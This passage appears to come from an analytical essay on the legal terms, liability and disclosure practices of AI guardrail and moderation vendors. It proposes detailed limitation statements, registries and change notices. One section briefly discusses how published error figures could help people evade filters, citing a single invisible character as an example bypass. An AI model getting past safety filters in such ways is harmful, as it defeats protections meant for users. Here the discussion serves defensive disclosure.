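AWS promises almost nothing about how well its guardrails work. In its customer agreement, AWS (2026) provides its services "as is" and disclaims every warranty it legally can, including that the services are "error free" or fit for a particular purpose. The agreement also replaces all earlier statements, "whether written or verbal". The 88% figure on the sales page for Bedrock Guardrails is therefore unlikely to count as a contractual promise, even if the shop bought the product because of it.

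Google's cloud terms are similar, at least in a Spanish translation that seems to be older than the English text of Google (2025). In it, Google disclaims any warranty that its services are free of errors. Both sides also accept that statements outside the contract, even negligent ones, give them no rights.

In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI warranted that its services would "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". If the moderation API stopped returning scores for one of its thirteen categories, a customer could complain that it no longer matched the documentation. A customer whose harmful posts slipped through would have a much weaker complaint, because OpenAI publishes no miss rate to compare the product against. Under this kind of warranty, a vendor takes a legal risk with every number it publishes but almost none with a hedged statement, which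 may be one reason vendors' documents so rarely include miss rates.

| Vendor | Promise about quality | Most the vendor pays | Outside claims the customer must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | None | 12 months' fees for the service at fault | Any over the customer's or its users' use of the service |
| Google | No warranty of error-free use | 12 months' fees for its cloud platform; $5,000 for free services | Those arising from the customer's application or data, or from prohibited uses |
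| OpenAI, May 2025 | Matches the documentation | 12 months' payments to OpenAI, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Those related to the customer's application or content, or to uses that break the agreement |

OpenAI replaced its agreement on 1 January 2026. The new version still excludes indirect damages such as lost profits, according to text quoted by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

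The caps are far smaller than the losses a bad filter can cause. The platform in the previous section receives 1,000 harmful posts a month. If those are 7% of its traffic, it has about 14,300 posts to check each month, which would cost roughly $14 at the Google prices Hartmann and colleagues list. At 50% recall, the missed posts would cost the platform $30,000 a year. If it bought nothing else from Google Cloud, it could recover at most about $170, and only after showing that Google had broken the contract. The limit would be higher, at $5,000, if Google had provided the service free.

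OpenAI's moderation API is free, so OpenAI's liability to a customer who buys nothing else from it would be capped at zero. All three vendors also exclude lost profits, so even a large cap might not help a platform that loses users and advertising because of missed content.

An indemnity, the duty to cover claims by third parties, can cost a deployer more than the liability cap does. If the poisoned customer sues AWS, the shop has to pay for AWS's defence and any damages. AWS's indemnity clause has no exception for harm caused by its own service, and the liability cap doesn't apply to the indemnity. Google's indemnity is narrower because it excludes claims to the extent that they arise from Google's own breach of the agreement.

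AWS states in its service terms that its AI services, including Bedrock, are not intended for critical systems that may lead to serious injury or death, and that customers are responsible for any resulting liability. This clause almost certainly covers a factory that uses Bedrock Guardrails to check an AI agent's commands to heavy machinery, though probably not a chatbot in a hardware shop. The factory's managers can tell from the clause that AWS holds the factory responsible if someone is hurt.

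Instructions in a user guide can become contractual duties too. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require customers to follow the documentation when using its APIs. Under OpenAI's moderation guide, developers should check for an error before reading the scores, so a developer who skipped that step would have trouble blaming OpenAI for posts that went unchecked.

Customers can also lose legal protection if they don't use a vendor's filters. OpenAI normally protects its API customers against claims that a model's output infringes a copyright, but not if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant filtering or safety features. AWS has a similar rule for its own generative models. Deployers get no promise in return about how well the filters work.

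Preview versions come with even less protection. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services under the 2025 agreement. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* generally restrict those products to evaluation and testing, so a deployer who used one to protect a live chatbot would usually breach the contract. But Google (2026) clarified in May that a preview component inside a finished service doesn't cancel Google's unrelated commitments for that service.

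Downloadable guardrails usually come with a licence instead of a service contract. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides software "as is" and leaves users to decide whether it suits their purpose. Users get no compensation if it fails, but they don't have to cover claims against OpenAI merely because they used it.

### When courts enforce these terms

US courts usually enforce clear disclaimers between businesses. The Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on sales that nearly every state has adopted, lets sellers exclude implied warranties with words such as "as is". It also lets them exclude liability for indirect losses unless the exclusion is unconscionable, which is hard for a business to show when its loss is purely commercial. The code applies to goods, which normally don't include cloud services, but courts tend to treat such clauses in service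 contracts much the same way.

Fraud and deliberate harm are the main exceptions. California law, which governs most disputes under the Google terms described above, doesn't let anyone contract out of liability for their own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's supreme court held that this rule also bars caps on damages for wilful injury, though not for an ordinary breach of contract.

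A vendor that knew its filter missed half of all threats but told customers it missed almost none might therefore lose its liability cap. A vendor that never measured the miss rate would be in a stronger position. An exception for gross negligence, like OpenAI's, might still remove the cap in some such cases, if a court thought that selling a safety filter without testing it was reckless enough.

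Many US courts also won't enforce an indemnity that makes a customer pay for the vendor's own negligence unless the contract makes that intention clear. The shop could argue that AWS's clause, though broad, doesn't mention AWS's negligence.

UK courts have more power to reject a vendor's standard terms. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Its standard terms can limit liability for breach of contract only as far as is reasonable. Courts consider the two sides' bargaining power, whether the customer knew about the term, and who could more easily have insured against the loss.

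In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd*, faulty software overstated a council's population by nearly 3,000, so the council set its local tax too low and lost over £1 million. The contract capped the supplier's liability at £100,000. The High Court found the cap unreasonable in 1994, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 1996. A small platform whose contract caps the supplier's liability at $170 could make a similar argument. But in *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a supplier's limits on liability because two experienced businesses had negotiated the contract on roughly equal terms.

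The 1977 Act may not help a UK deployer if foreign law governs its contract. OpenAI's agreement adds another obstacle by requiring both sides to settle disputes through binding arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so other customers may never learn that a moderation product failed badly enough to prompt a claim.

### What a warning does for an injured person

The poisoned customer never agreed to AWS's terms, so the cap doesn't bind him. US courts often follow the *Restatement of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law. Under its product liability volume, a seller's disclaimer doesn't reduce a valid claim for physical injury from a new product.

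Warnings can still help the vendor, because they bear on whether the product was defective. Under the *Restatement*, a product is defective if reasonable warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the seller left them out. But if the vendor could reasonably have designed the danger out, it has to do so instead of warning about it. Suppose a guardrail doesn't recognise common dangerous mixtures of household chemicals, and a few hundred training examples would fix that. Disclosing the gap in the model card probably wouldn't be enough.

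Courts rarely give much credit to a general warning, because they normally ask whether it explained the particular danger well enough for someone to avoid it. A deployer who reads that a guardrail "might not be perfectly accurate" doesn't learn that it struggles with chemistry. The *Restatement* also requires no warning about obvious dangers, and every developer knows that classifiers make mistakes, so a vendor who publishes only that hedge has warned about something it didn't need to mention.

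The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. Guardrail vendors write for deployers, and a customer using a shop's chatbot will never see the model card. US courts sometimes let a supplier rely on a knowledgeable business to pass on a warning or take precautions, but the business needs specific information to do so. The injured person usually also has to show that a better warning would have made a difference, which would be difficult if the shop's developers had never opened the documentation.

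A specific warning can weaken the deployer's legal position. If the vendor had warned that its guardrail often misses dangerous chemical advice, the customer's lawyer would ask why the shop used it without another check. Even without that warning, the shop would be easy to blame because it chose to offer the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages and rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told him.

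A guardrail's records can also be evidence against the company using it. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm. That claim concerns what the company did with the flags, so a disclaimer about accuracy would not rebut it.

US claims against guardrail vendors are uncertain partly because it is unclear whether software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that a chatbot app could be a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A guardrail's failure to block dangerous advice involves both the design of the software and the ideas expressed in the advice.

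The other is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. A forum whose filter misses a threat will therefore often have no liability to pass on. The law also protects companies that supply tools for blocking material, so someone whose harmless posts are wrongly blocked has little chance of successfully suing the filter's vendor. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), a federal appeals court applied this protection to Kaspersky, whose security software had blocked Zango's programs. It is doubtful that Section 230 covers a chatbot's replies, because the deployer's own system writes them.

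### The EU's new rules on defective software

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes it easier for injured people to claim against software companies. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Software counts as a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it through the cloud. Guardrails already on the market by then remain under the older rules, though a substantial enough update could bring them under the new rules.

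Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, so the shop can't use it to recover its own losses. A person can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that they don't use for work. They can't claim for discrimination or purely financial loss alone. The directive therefore doesn't cover most of the harm from false flags, such as the income a small seller loses when a filter keeps hiding her advertisements.

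A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider its instructions and warnings, but also its design and foreseeable use. If a product is meant to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to do so, a rule that very likely applies to guardrails. Not every miss is a defect, because nobody can reasonably expect a filter to catch everything. But a vendor who advertised near-perfect protection would have raised people's expectations.

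According to the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers can't escape liability just by listing every conceivable side effect. A blanket warning such as "may produce errors" should therefore give a manufacturer very little protection.

A contract can't limit or exclude liability to the injured person either. The shop may well count as the manufacturer of a chatbot offered under its own name, and the guardrail vendor as the manufacturer of a component. If the guardrail was defective, the customer could claim the full amount from either company. But the directive leaves it to national law to decide how the two companies then divide that amount, and their contract can affect the division. The shop might pay the customer €100,000 and recover only a year's guardrail fees from the vendor.

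Free guardrails could leave deployers more exposed to liability. The directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside commercial activity. According to the recitals, a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects even though the developers aren't. A volunteer project would clearly qualify for the exemption, but a guardrail that a large AI company gives away might not, because the download may help the company sell other services.

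Companies also have to hand over evidence if the claimant presents a plausible case and a court orders it, which could reveal internal tests that a vendor never published. If a company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but an internal report on that failure would defeat the defence. Member states may restrict or drop this defence, so the outcome could differ between countries.

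It is still unclear whether the directive covers harm caused by bad information. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that wrong advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. The new directive likewise excludes information as such. The shop's vendor would argue that the customer followed bad advice. The customer would reply that the guardrail is software designed specifically to stop that advice. The customer's argument seems better, though no court has had a chance to apply the new rules to it.

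### How US regulators treated Evolv and Workado

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading claims without proving that a vendor broke a contract or that anyone was harmed. It expects companies to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. An "as is" clause is no defence, and under FTC policy since 1983, fine print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline.

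Evolv Technologies sells AI scanners that are supposed to find weapons while letting people walk through with their keys and phones. In November 2024, the FTC accused it of exaggerating how well the scanners worked, including in schools. According to the agency, one school's scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing, and when the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. Deployers face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms when they change a guardrail's threshold, but Evolv's advertising had suggested that schools could have both accuracy and convenience.

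The settlement bars Evolv from misrepresenting how well its scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless items. Evolv also had to let certain schools cancel their contracts. For a customer with a bad safety product, being able to cancel may be more useful than a claim for damages under a low cap.

Workado's case is even closer to guardrails because its product was a text classifier. The company advertised that its detector was 98% accurate at telling AI-written text from human writing. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that independent tests had found it only 53% accurate on general text, and that the model's developer had trained it to classify academic writing. An order finalized in August 2025 requires Workado to have and keep competent and reliable evidence for any claim about the detector's effectiveness. Workado must also notify customers and report to the FTC on its compliance.

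A scope limit such as "Tested on academic writing only" could have prevented much of that problem, because bloggers and marketing companies would have known to run their own tests first. A guardrail vendor would make much the same mistake by measuring 98% recall on explicit slurs and advertising "98% of hate speech blocked".

The FTC might also take an interest in AWS's "up to 88%" claim. In 2012, after cases against five window companies, the agency told advertisers using "up to" that they should be able to show that customers are likely to get the maximum result under normal conditions. That advice concerned consumers, who may read advertisements less critically than a company's engineers do. AWS may also have good evidence for its figure.

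### Is it fair to leave the risk with deployers?

Vendors can reasonably argue that deployers control many of the errors. A deployer chooses the threshold, decides whether people review the flagged posts, and knows its own users. If the hardware shop sets Bedrock's filters to low strength, it has chosen to let more content through.

A vendor that had to cover its customers' losses from harmful content its filter missed would probably raise its price for everyone. A knitting forum and a mental health chatbot may pay the same amount per message, although a miss could cost the chatbot's operator thousands of times as much, so the forum would in effect be paying for the chatbot's insurance. OpenAI could hardly offer a free moderation API on those terms. Some small platforms would then go without a filter, and their users would be less safe.

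This argument doesn't work for weaknesses that only the vendor knows about. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That is usually the deployer when the problem is a badly chosen threshold, but it was clearly Jigsaw in the case of Perspective's limit of 501 characters. Jigsaw could have warned everybody with one sentence, whereas each deployer would have had to discover the limit by experiment. The same goes for hosted models that vendors update without asking deployers. A deployer can keep retesting AWS's filters, but AWS knows when it has changed them and what its own tests found.

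Large companies often negotiate their terms, but a start-up that accepts AWS's agreement by clicking a button doesn't, and it would find a similar liability cap at Google or OpenAI. A vendor could argue that unhappy deployers are free to negotiate or go elsewhere, but that argument is weaker for such start-ups.

The present contracts don't distinguish between disclosed and undisclosed weaknesses. A vendor who publishes a miss rate for every category gets the same liability cap as one who publishes nothing, so the cap gives neither a reason to disclose more. One alternative is to cap liability only for weaknesses the vendor has disclosed. Deployers would then bear the cost of missed slang if the vendor had warned them about it, and the vendor would pay in full for failures caused by a length limit it never mentioned.

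Vendors would object that they can't list failures they don't know about. They could limit the promise to failures that appear in their own test results, but then the vendor who tested least would have the least to disclose. To avoid that, the contract would also have to specify which tests the vendor must run.

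## What should a limitation statement contain?

A limitation statement should let a deployer repeat the vendor's test and judge whether its own traffic resembles the test data. It should therefore give the version, the threshold, the false positive and false negative rates, the categories where the product performs worst, and a list of untested uses. Researchers asked for nearly all of this in 2018, and EU law now requires online platforms to provide parts of it.

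### What researchers have asked for

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a one- to two-page record for every model. Developers would break results down by group, such as age or race, and by condition, such as poor lighting for a camera. They would explain their choice of threshold and give confidence intervals where possible. If they expected a factor to matter but couldn't test it, they would say why. The paper also suggests testing on two datasets, one that resembles normal use and one of harder cases. It gives concrete examples of unsuitable uses, such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one).

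The paper's two sample cards differ in how useful they are. The card for a smile detector gives four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% intervals. The card for Perspective gives only a version of AUC for each group name. It shows a deployer that the first version performed poorly on words such as "gay" and "lesbian" and that the fifth did better, but not how many toxic comments either version missed. The card does state that Jigsaw didn't intend the product for fully automated moderation.

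*EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting test results, points out that the model card template has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. A developer can therefore fill in every section without reporting any safety evaluations.

Hartmann and colleagues want vendors to explain how to use a product as well as how it performs, including recommended thresholds for specific uses, worked examples and warnings about where the model tends to fail. Perspective's documentation already explained how to interpret a score of 0.7 versus 0.9. For the Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI products, the researchers couldn't find basic facts such as the version history or a detailed account of what the model treats as hate speech. Deployers need that account to interpret an error rate for hate speech.

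### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring a good limitation statement. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for a high-risk AI system to give its expected accuracy, the metrics used, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, so a warning that the system "may produce errors" would clearly not be enough. The instructions must also cover performance for specific groups "when appropriate", and any changes the provider had already planned when it first assessed the system.

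These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Lawmakers postponed both dates in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

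Most guardrails will probably never count as high-risk systems themselves. Neither article discussed here mentions guardrails, and a filter on a hardware shop's chatbot is very unlikely to qualify. A guardrail that checks an AI agent's commands to a water plant might qualify, because the Act's list includes safety components of critical infrastructure.

More often, a guardrail will be one component of another company's high-risk system, such as an assistant that screens job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the component's supplier and the system's provider to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think tank report, interprets this as covering any third party that supplies tools, services or models for such a system. On that reading, a guardrail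 vendor would have to give the provider any error rates it needs to comply, but wouldn't have to publish them.

Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. This exemption will often cover downloadable guardrails. It is less clear whether it applies when a vendor makes a guardrail by training a general-purpose model further, as OpenAI and NVIDIA did.

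Another part of Article 25 covers companies that turn an existing AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must tell them about "known limitations and failure modes", which is the information that deployers of guardrails lack. But this duty doesn't apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one, so a vendor could avoid listing known failures by adding one sentence to its terms.

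The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) take a stricter view of such sentences in a related context. Under the draft, a provider can't keep its system out of the high-risk class merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms if its marketing promotes those uses. The Commission wants providers to describe limits on use "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all their materials, which would include sales pages. It is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could apply the same principle.

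### Standards for measuring and reporting errors

The AI Act doesn't prescribe how to measure accuracy and leaves much of the detail to technical standards. According to the European Parliament, standards bodies had published only one of the standards that give a presumption of compliance by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

Other standards are voluntary. ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, published a specification for measuring the performance of machine-learning classifiers in 2022 (ISO/IEC TS 4213) and standard terms for information about AI systems in 2025 (ISO/IEC 12792). In the US, NIST released an outline in 2025 for a standard on documenting datasets and models, as part of a pilot project. In this project, NIST writes a preliminary text with public comments and then passes it to a standards body. All three documents cover AI in general. Artificial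 Analysis notes that there is no common standard for evaluating guardrails.

### What platforms already have to report

Online platforms in the EU already have to publish error rates for their automated moderation. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error", as *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) explains. Under the official template, platforms report accuracy, precision and recall, and how they calculated them. Very large platforms must break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language. Platforms had to start collecting data for the new template on 1 July 2025, and the first reports were due in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*.

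The first results are hard to interpret. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that YouTube reported a recall near zero for users' content and near 100% for advertisements. YouTube's filters may perform that differently on the two, or YouTube may have counted them differently.

The template asks for recall "for automatically removed content", but recall also depends on the posts that the filter missed, which it did not remove. Suppose a platform's software removes 900 posts, of which 810 broke the rules. Precision is 90%. If the platform counts as misses only the 90 rule-breaking posts that users later reported, recall is 810 out of 900, or 90%. If a random sample of the remaining posts suggests that the software missed 8,000, recall is about 9%. The platform could enter either figure in the template.

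In a limitation statement, the method behind a number is as important as the number itself. Before the new template, many platforms gave no clear method for their statistics, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025).

The template doesn't include the false-positive rate, but readers can calculate it if a platform measured accuracy, precision and recall on the same sample. For example, an accuracy of 94%, precision of 55% and recall of 80% together imply that about 7% of the sample was harmful and that the filter wrongly flagged about 5% of the rest.

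These duties fall on platforms, not on the vendors of moderation APIs. But a platform that uses a vendor's API has to report on that API's errors, so it has good reason to demand error figures from the vendor.

### How medical tests report their errors

Makers of medical tests have published this kind of information for decades. US regulations require a laboratory test's labelling to state its limitations and, where appropriate, its sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate). The manufacturer must also summarise the data behind those figures.

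The history of BinaxNOW, Abbott's rapid test for COVID-19, shows why the summary of the data matters. When US regulators authorised the test in August 2020, Abbott reported that it had detected 34 of 35 infections, or 97%, in people who had developed symptoms within the past seven days. With more patients of the same kind, the figure fell to 99 of 117, or 85%. In January 2021 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a study from Arizona in which the test detected 64% of infections in people with symptoms and 36% in people without. An employer who wanted to screen staff without symptoms could have seen from Abbott's description of the patients that the 97% figure didn't apply to those staff.

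The Arizona figures also depended on what counted as an infection. The researchers used a sensitive laboratory method that can detect traces of virus after a person has stopped being infectious. When they counted only samples from which they could grow live virus, the rapid test detected 93% of infections in people with symptoms and 79% in people without. Under US guidance, manufacturers should report "agreement" instead of sensitivity when no comparison method is reliable enough to count as the truth. Guardrail testers could easily adopt this rule. The 22% recall that Harsh and colleagues reported for Llama Guard 4 on web sentences would then become "22% agreement with Perspective on toxic text", and few readers would mistake that for a miss rate of 78%.

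Some features of medical labelling don't carry over to guardrails. Doctors mostly agree on what an infection is, but people disagree about what counts as hate, so a guardrail vendor also has to publish its policy for labelling content. A guardrail's figures will go out of date sooner than a medical test's, because people who want to get past a filter change their wording in response to published error rates. US regulators also review the evidence for many medical tests before sale, while guardrail vendors generally face no such review.

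### One hedge, rewritten

A vendor could replace "might not be perfectly accurate" with a statement like the one below. The product and its figures are imaginary.

> At a threshold of 0.6, version 2.1 caught 180 of 200 harmful messages (90%; 95% interval 85% to 93%) and wrongly flagged 60 of 2,000 harmless ones (3%; 95% interval 2.3% to 3.8%). The messages are a random sample of customer chats from four English-language online shops in September 2026. Two moderators labelled each message under the attached policy. Recall was lowest for threats (38 of 50). False flags were most common on questions about household chemicals (22 of 100). Nobody has tested version 2.1 on other languages, messages over 1,000 characters, AI agents' tool calls or deliberate evasion. An outside laboratory, paid by the vendor, ran this test, the only one of this version so far, on 5 October 2026.

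Another tester could prove this statement wrong. If a second laboratory ran version 2.1 at the same threshold on similar messages and caught only 140 of 200, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

A buyer can also use the statement to decide whether to hire reviewers. The platform described earlier, which loses $5 for each missed post, should hire them only if recall is below 70%. The entire interval, 85% to 93%, is above that, so the platform doesn't need reviewers if its harmful posts resemble those in the test. For a forum where nearly all the harmful posts are threats, the relevant figure is the recall for threats, which is 38 of 50, or 76%, with an interval of about 63% to 86%. That interval includes 70%, so the forum should test more threats before deciding.

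The statement omits precision because each deployer can calculate it from the share of its own traffic that is harmful. If 1% of a deployer's traffic is harmful, only 23% of this filter's flags would be correct.

The interval for recall is fairly wide because 200 harmful messages is a small sample. With 720 caught out of 800, it would narrow to about 88% to 92%. But a larger sample reduces only the error due to chance, so it wouldn't correct bad labels or make the four shops more representative of a dating app.

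Even the effect of chance can be larger than the interval suggests. Suppose the 200 harmful messages came from 40 customers who sent five each. If the filter either catches all five of a customer's messages or misses all five, the sample is only as informative as 40 messages from different customers. The interval should then run from about 77% to 96%. Vendors should also state how many people wrote the test messages, or avoid taking more than one from each person.

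### Would specific figures help attackers?

Hartmann and colleagues accept that platforms may withhold information for fear of helping people evade moderation. As a counterexample, they cite Perspective, whose vendor disclosed much more than its competitors. This shows that a vendor can run such a product openly, but the researchers don't report whether the openness made evasion easier.

A better reply is that an average miss rate tells attackers little that they couldn't learn by sending a dozen messages.

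A working method of evasion is different. If adding one invisible character gets any message past the filter, publishing that fact before a fix exists would do real damage. Software companies often warn those affected by a security flaw privately, then publish the details once it is fixed. Guardrail vendors could do the same, with a fixed deadline so that they can't postpone publication forever.

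### Cheating and shared registries

The imaginary statement gives the number of tests because a vendor can report an impressive figure without lying if it runs many tests and publishes only the best result. Suppose a filter's true recall is 85% and the vendor runs 20 equally difficult tests with 200 harmful messages each. The best of the 20 results will typically be about 90% through luck alone. If the vendor publishes only that result, even its confidence interval will be misleading.

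Training on the test items is another way to cheat, and fresh data is the best protection against it. Antivirus testing laboratories collect new malicious programs for each round, so companies can't prepare for the exact samples. A guardrail laboratory could write or collect new messages every few months and publish the old ones so that others could check its labels.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* acknowledges that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and also recommends outside audits. Few outside results are available to compare so far. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public registry of about 100,000 test results for 5,816 AI models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, all the results came from a single party. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the registry's 5% threshold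 about half the time. Different settings could explain many of these gaps, but readers usually can't tell, because 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

A similar registry for guardrails would expose some problems even without new tests. For example, NVIDIA's two cards for Nemotron 3.5 give different F1 scores for the same benchmark, and a registry would list them side by side. Reuel and colleagues trace each score to the exact part of a benchmark and measure behind it. A guardrail entry would also need the threshold and any policy the tester wrote.

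To prevent selective reporting, vendors would have to register each test before running it. The registry would then show which results never appeared.

### Who pays for the tests?

The test in the imaginary statement is affordable even for a small vendor. Two people who each label 2,200 messages at 30 seconds per message need about 37 hours in total. Running the messages through the vendor's own filter costs almost nothing. Outside testing costs more, and finding enough examples of rare harms is expensive for everyone.

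A fair rule would let small vendors test less but require them to disclose what they haven't tested. "Nobody has tested this filter on encouragement of self-harm" is easy to write and far more useful than "may make errors". Large vendors or public bodies could share collections of rare examples, under suitable controls, so that start-ups don't have to build their own.

Documentation also takes time to write. Reuel and colleagues note that forms and checklists that developers must fill in by hand duplicate work and have had little uptake, so their registry takes most of its information from existing sources. But good documentation may attract some customers. Liang and colleagues found some evidence of this in one of the two batches of cards they wrote.

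### Keeping the figures current

If a vendor updates its model every month, published figures may soon be wrong, so a limitation statement should give their date and the model version. Frequent updates also strengthen the case for change notices, which would tell deployers about an update before it takes effect.

A useful notice would give recall and the false-positive rate for both versions, on the same messages and at the same threshold. An unchanged AUC isn't enough, since Shire and Kim found that false flags could triple while AUC stayed the same.

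Even when recall is unchanged, the notice should give the number of new catches and new misses in each category. Suppose both versions catch 180 of the 200 harmful messages, but the new one catches 12 that the old one missed and misses 12 that the old one caught. Recall is still 90%. If the 12 new misses are all threats, though, recall on threats could fall from 38 of 50 to as low as 30 of 50.

Deployers also need time to react. A vendor could keep the old version available for, say, 60 days, so customers can test both versions on their own messages and choose a new threshold. An urgent fix for a new kind of attack shouldn't have to wait that long, but the vendor can still send the notice the same day.

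### Rewarding vendors who are specific

The hardest objection to answer is legal. Under a warranty like the one in OpenAI's 2025 agreement, publishing a number is riskier than publishing a hedged statement, so a vendor's lawyers have good reason to delete the numbers, and appeals to honesty are unlikely to change that.

Reporting a result as a past measurement removes part of the risk. "Version 2.1 caught 180 of 200 messages in this test" stays true if a customer gets a worse result, whereas "Version 2.1 catches 90% of harmful messages" sounds like a promise about the customer's own traffic.

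Lawmakers could remove more of the legal risk of disclosing limitations. In 1998, the US Congress wanted companies to share what they knew about the Year 2000 problem, a fault in how many computers stored dates, so it passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. The act made it much harder to sue a company over an incorrect statement about the problem, unless the company had known the statement was false. It did not excuse companies for the faulty computers themselves.

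A similar law for guardrails could protect a vendor that publishes a dated test result and its method, if the result later proves unrepresentative. To keep the protection, the vendor would have to disclose every other test of the same version, including unfavorable ones. Hedged statements would get no protection, so vagueness would no longer be the safest choice. The vendor would remain as liable as before for the product's failures, and an injured person could still use the published figures as evidence of what the vendor knew. Some lawyers would worry about that use, but barring it would take evidence away from the people the filter failed to protect.

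Contracts could change sooner than the law. Article 25 allows the Commission's AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for companies that supply components of high-risk systems. Those terms could include a limitation statement, a duty to give notice of changes, and a clause stating that test results are not guarantees. A start-up that can't negotiate with a large vendor could at least ask why the vendor won't accept the official wording.
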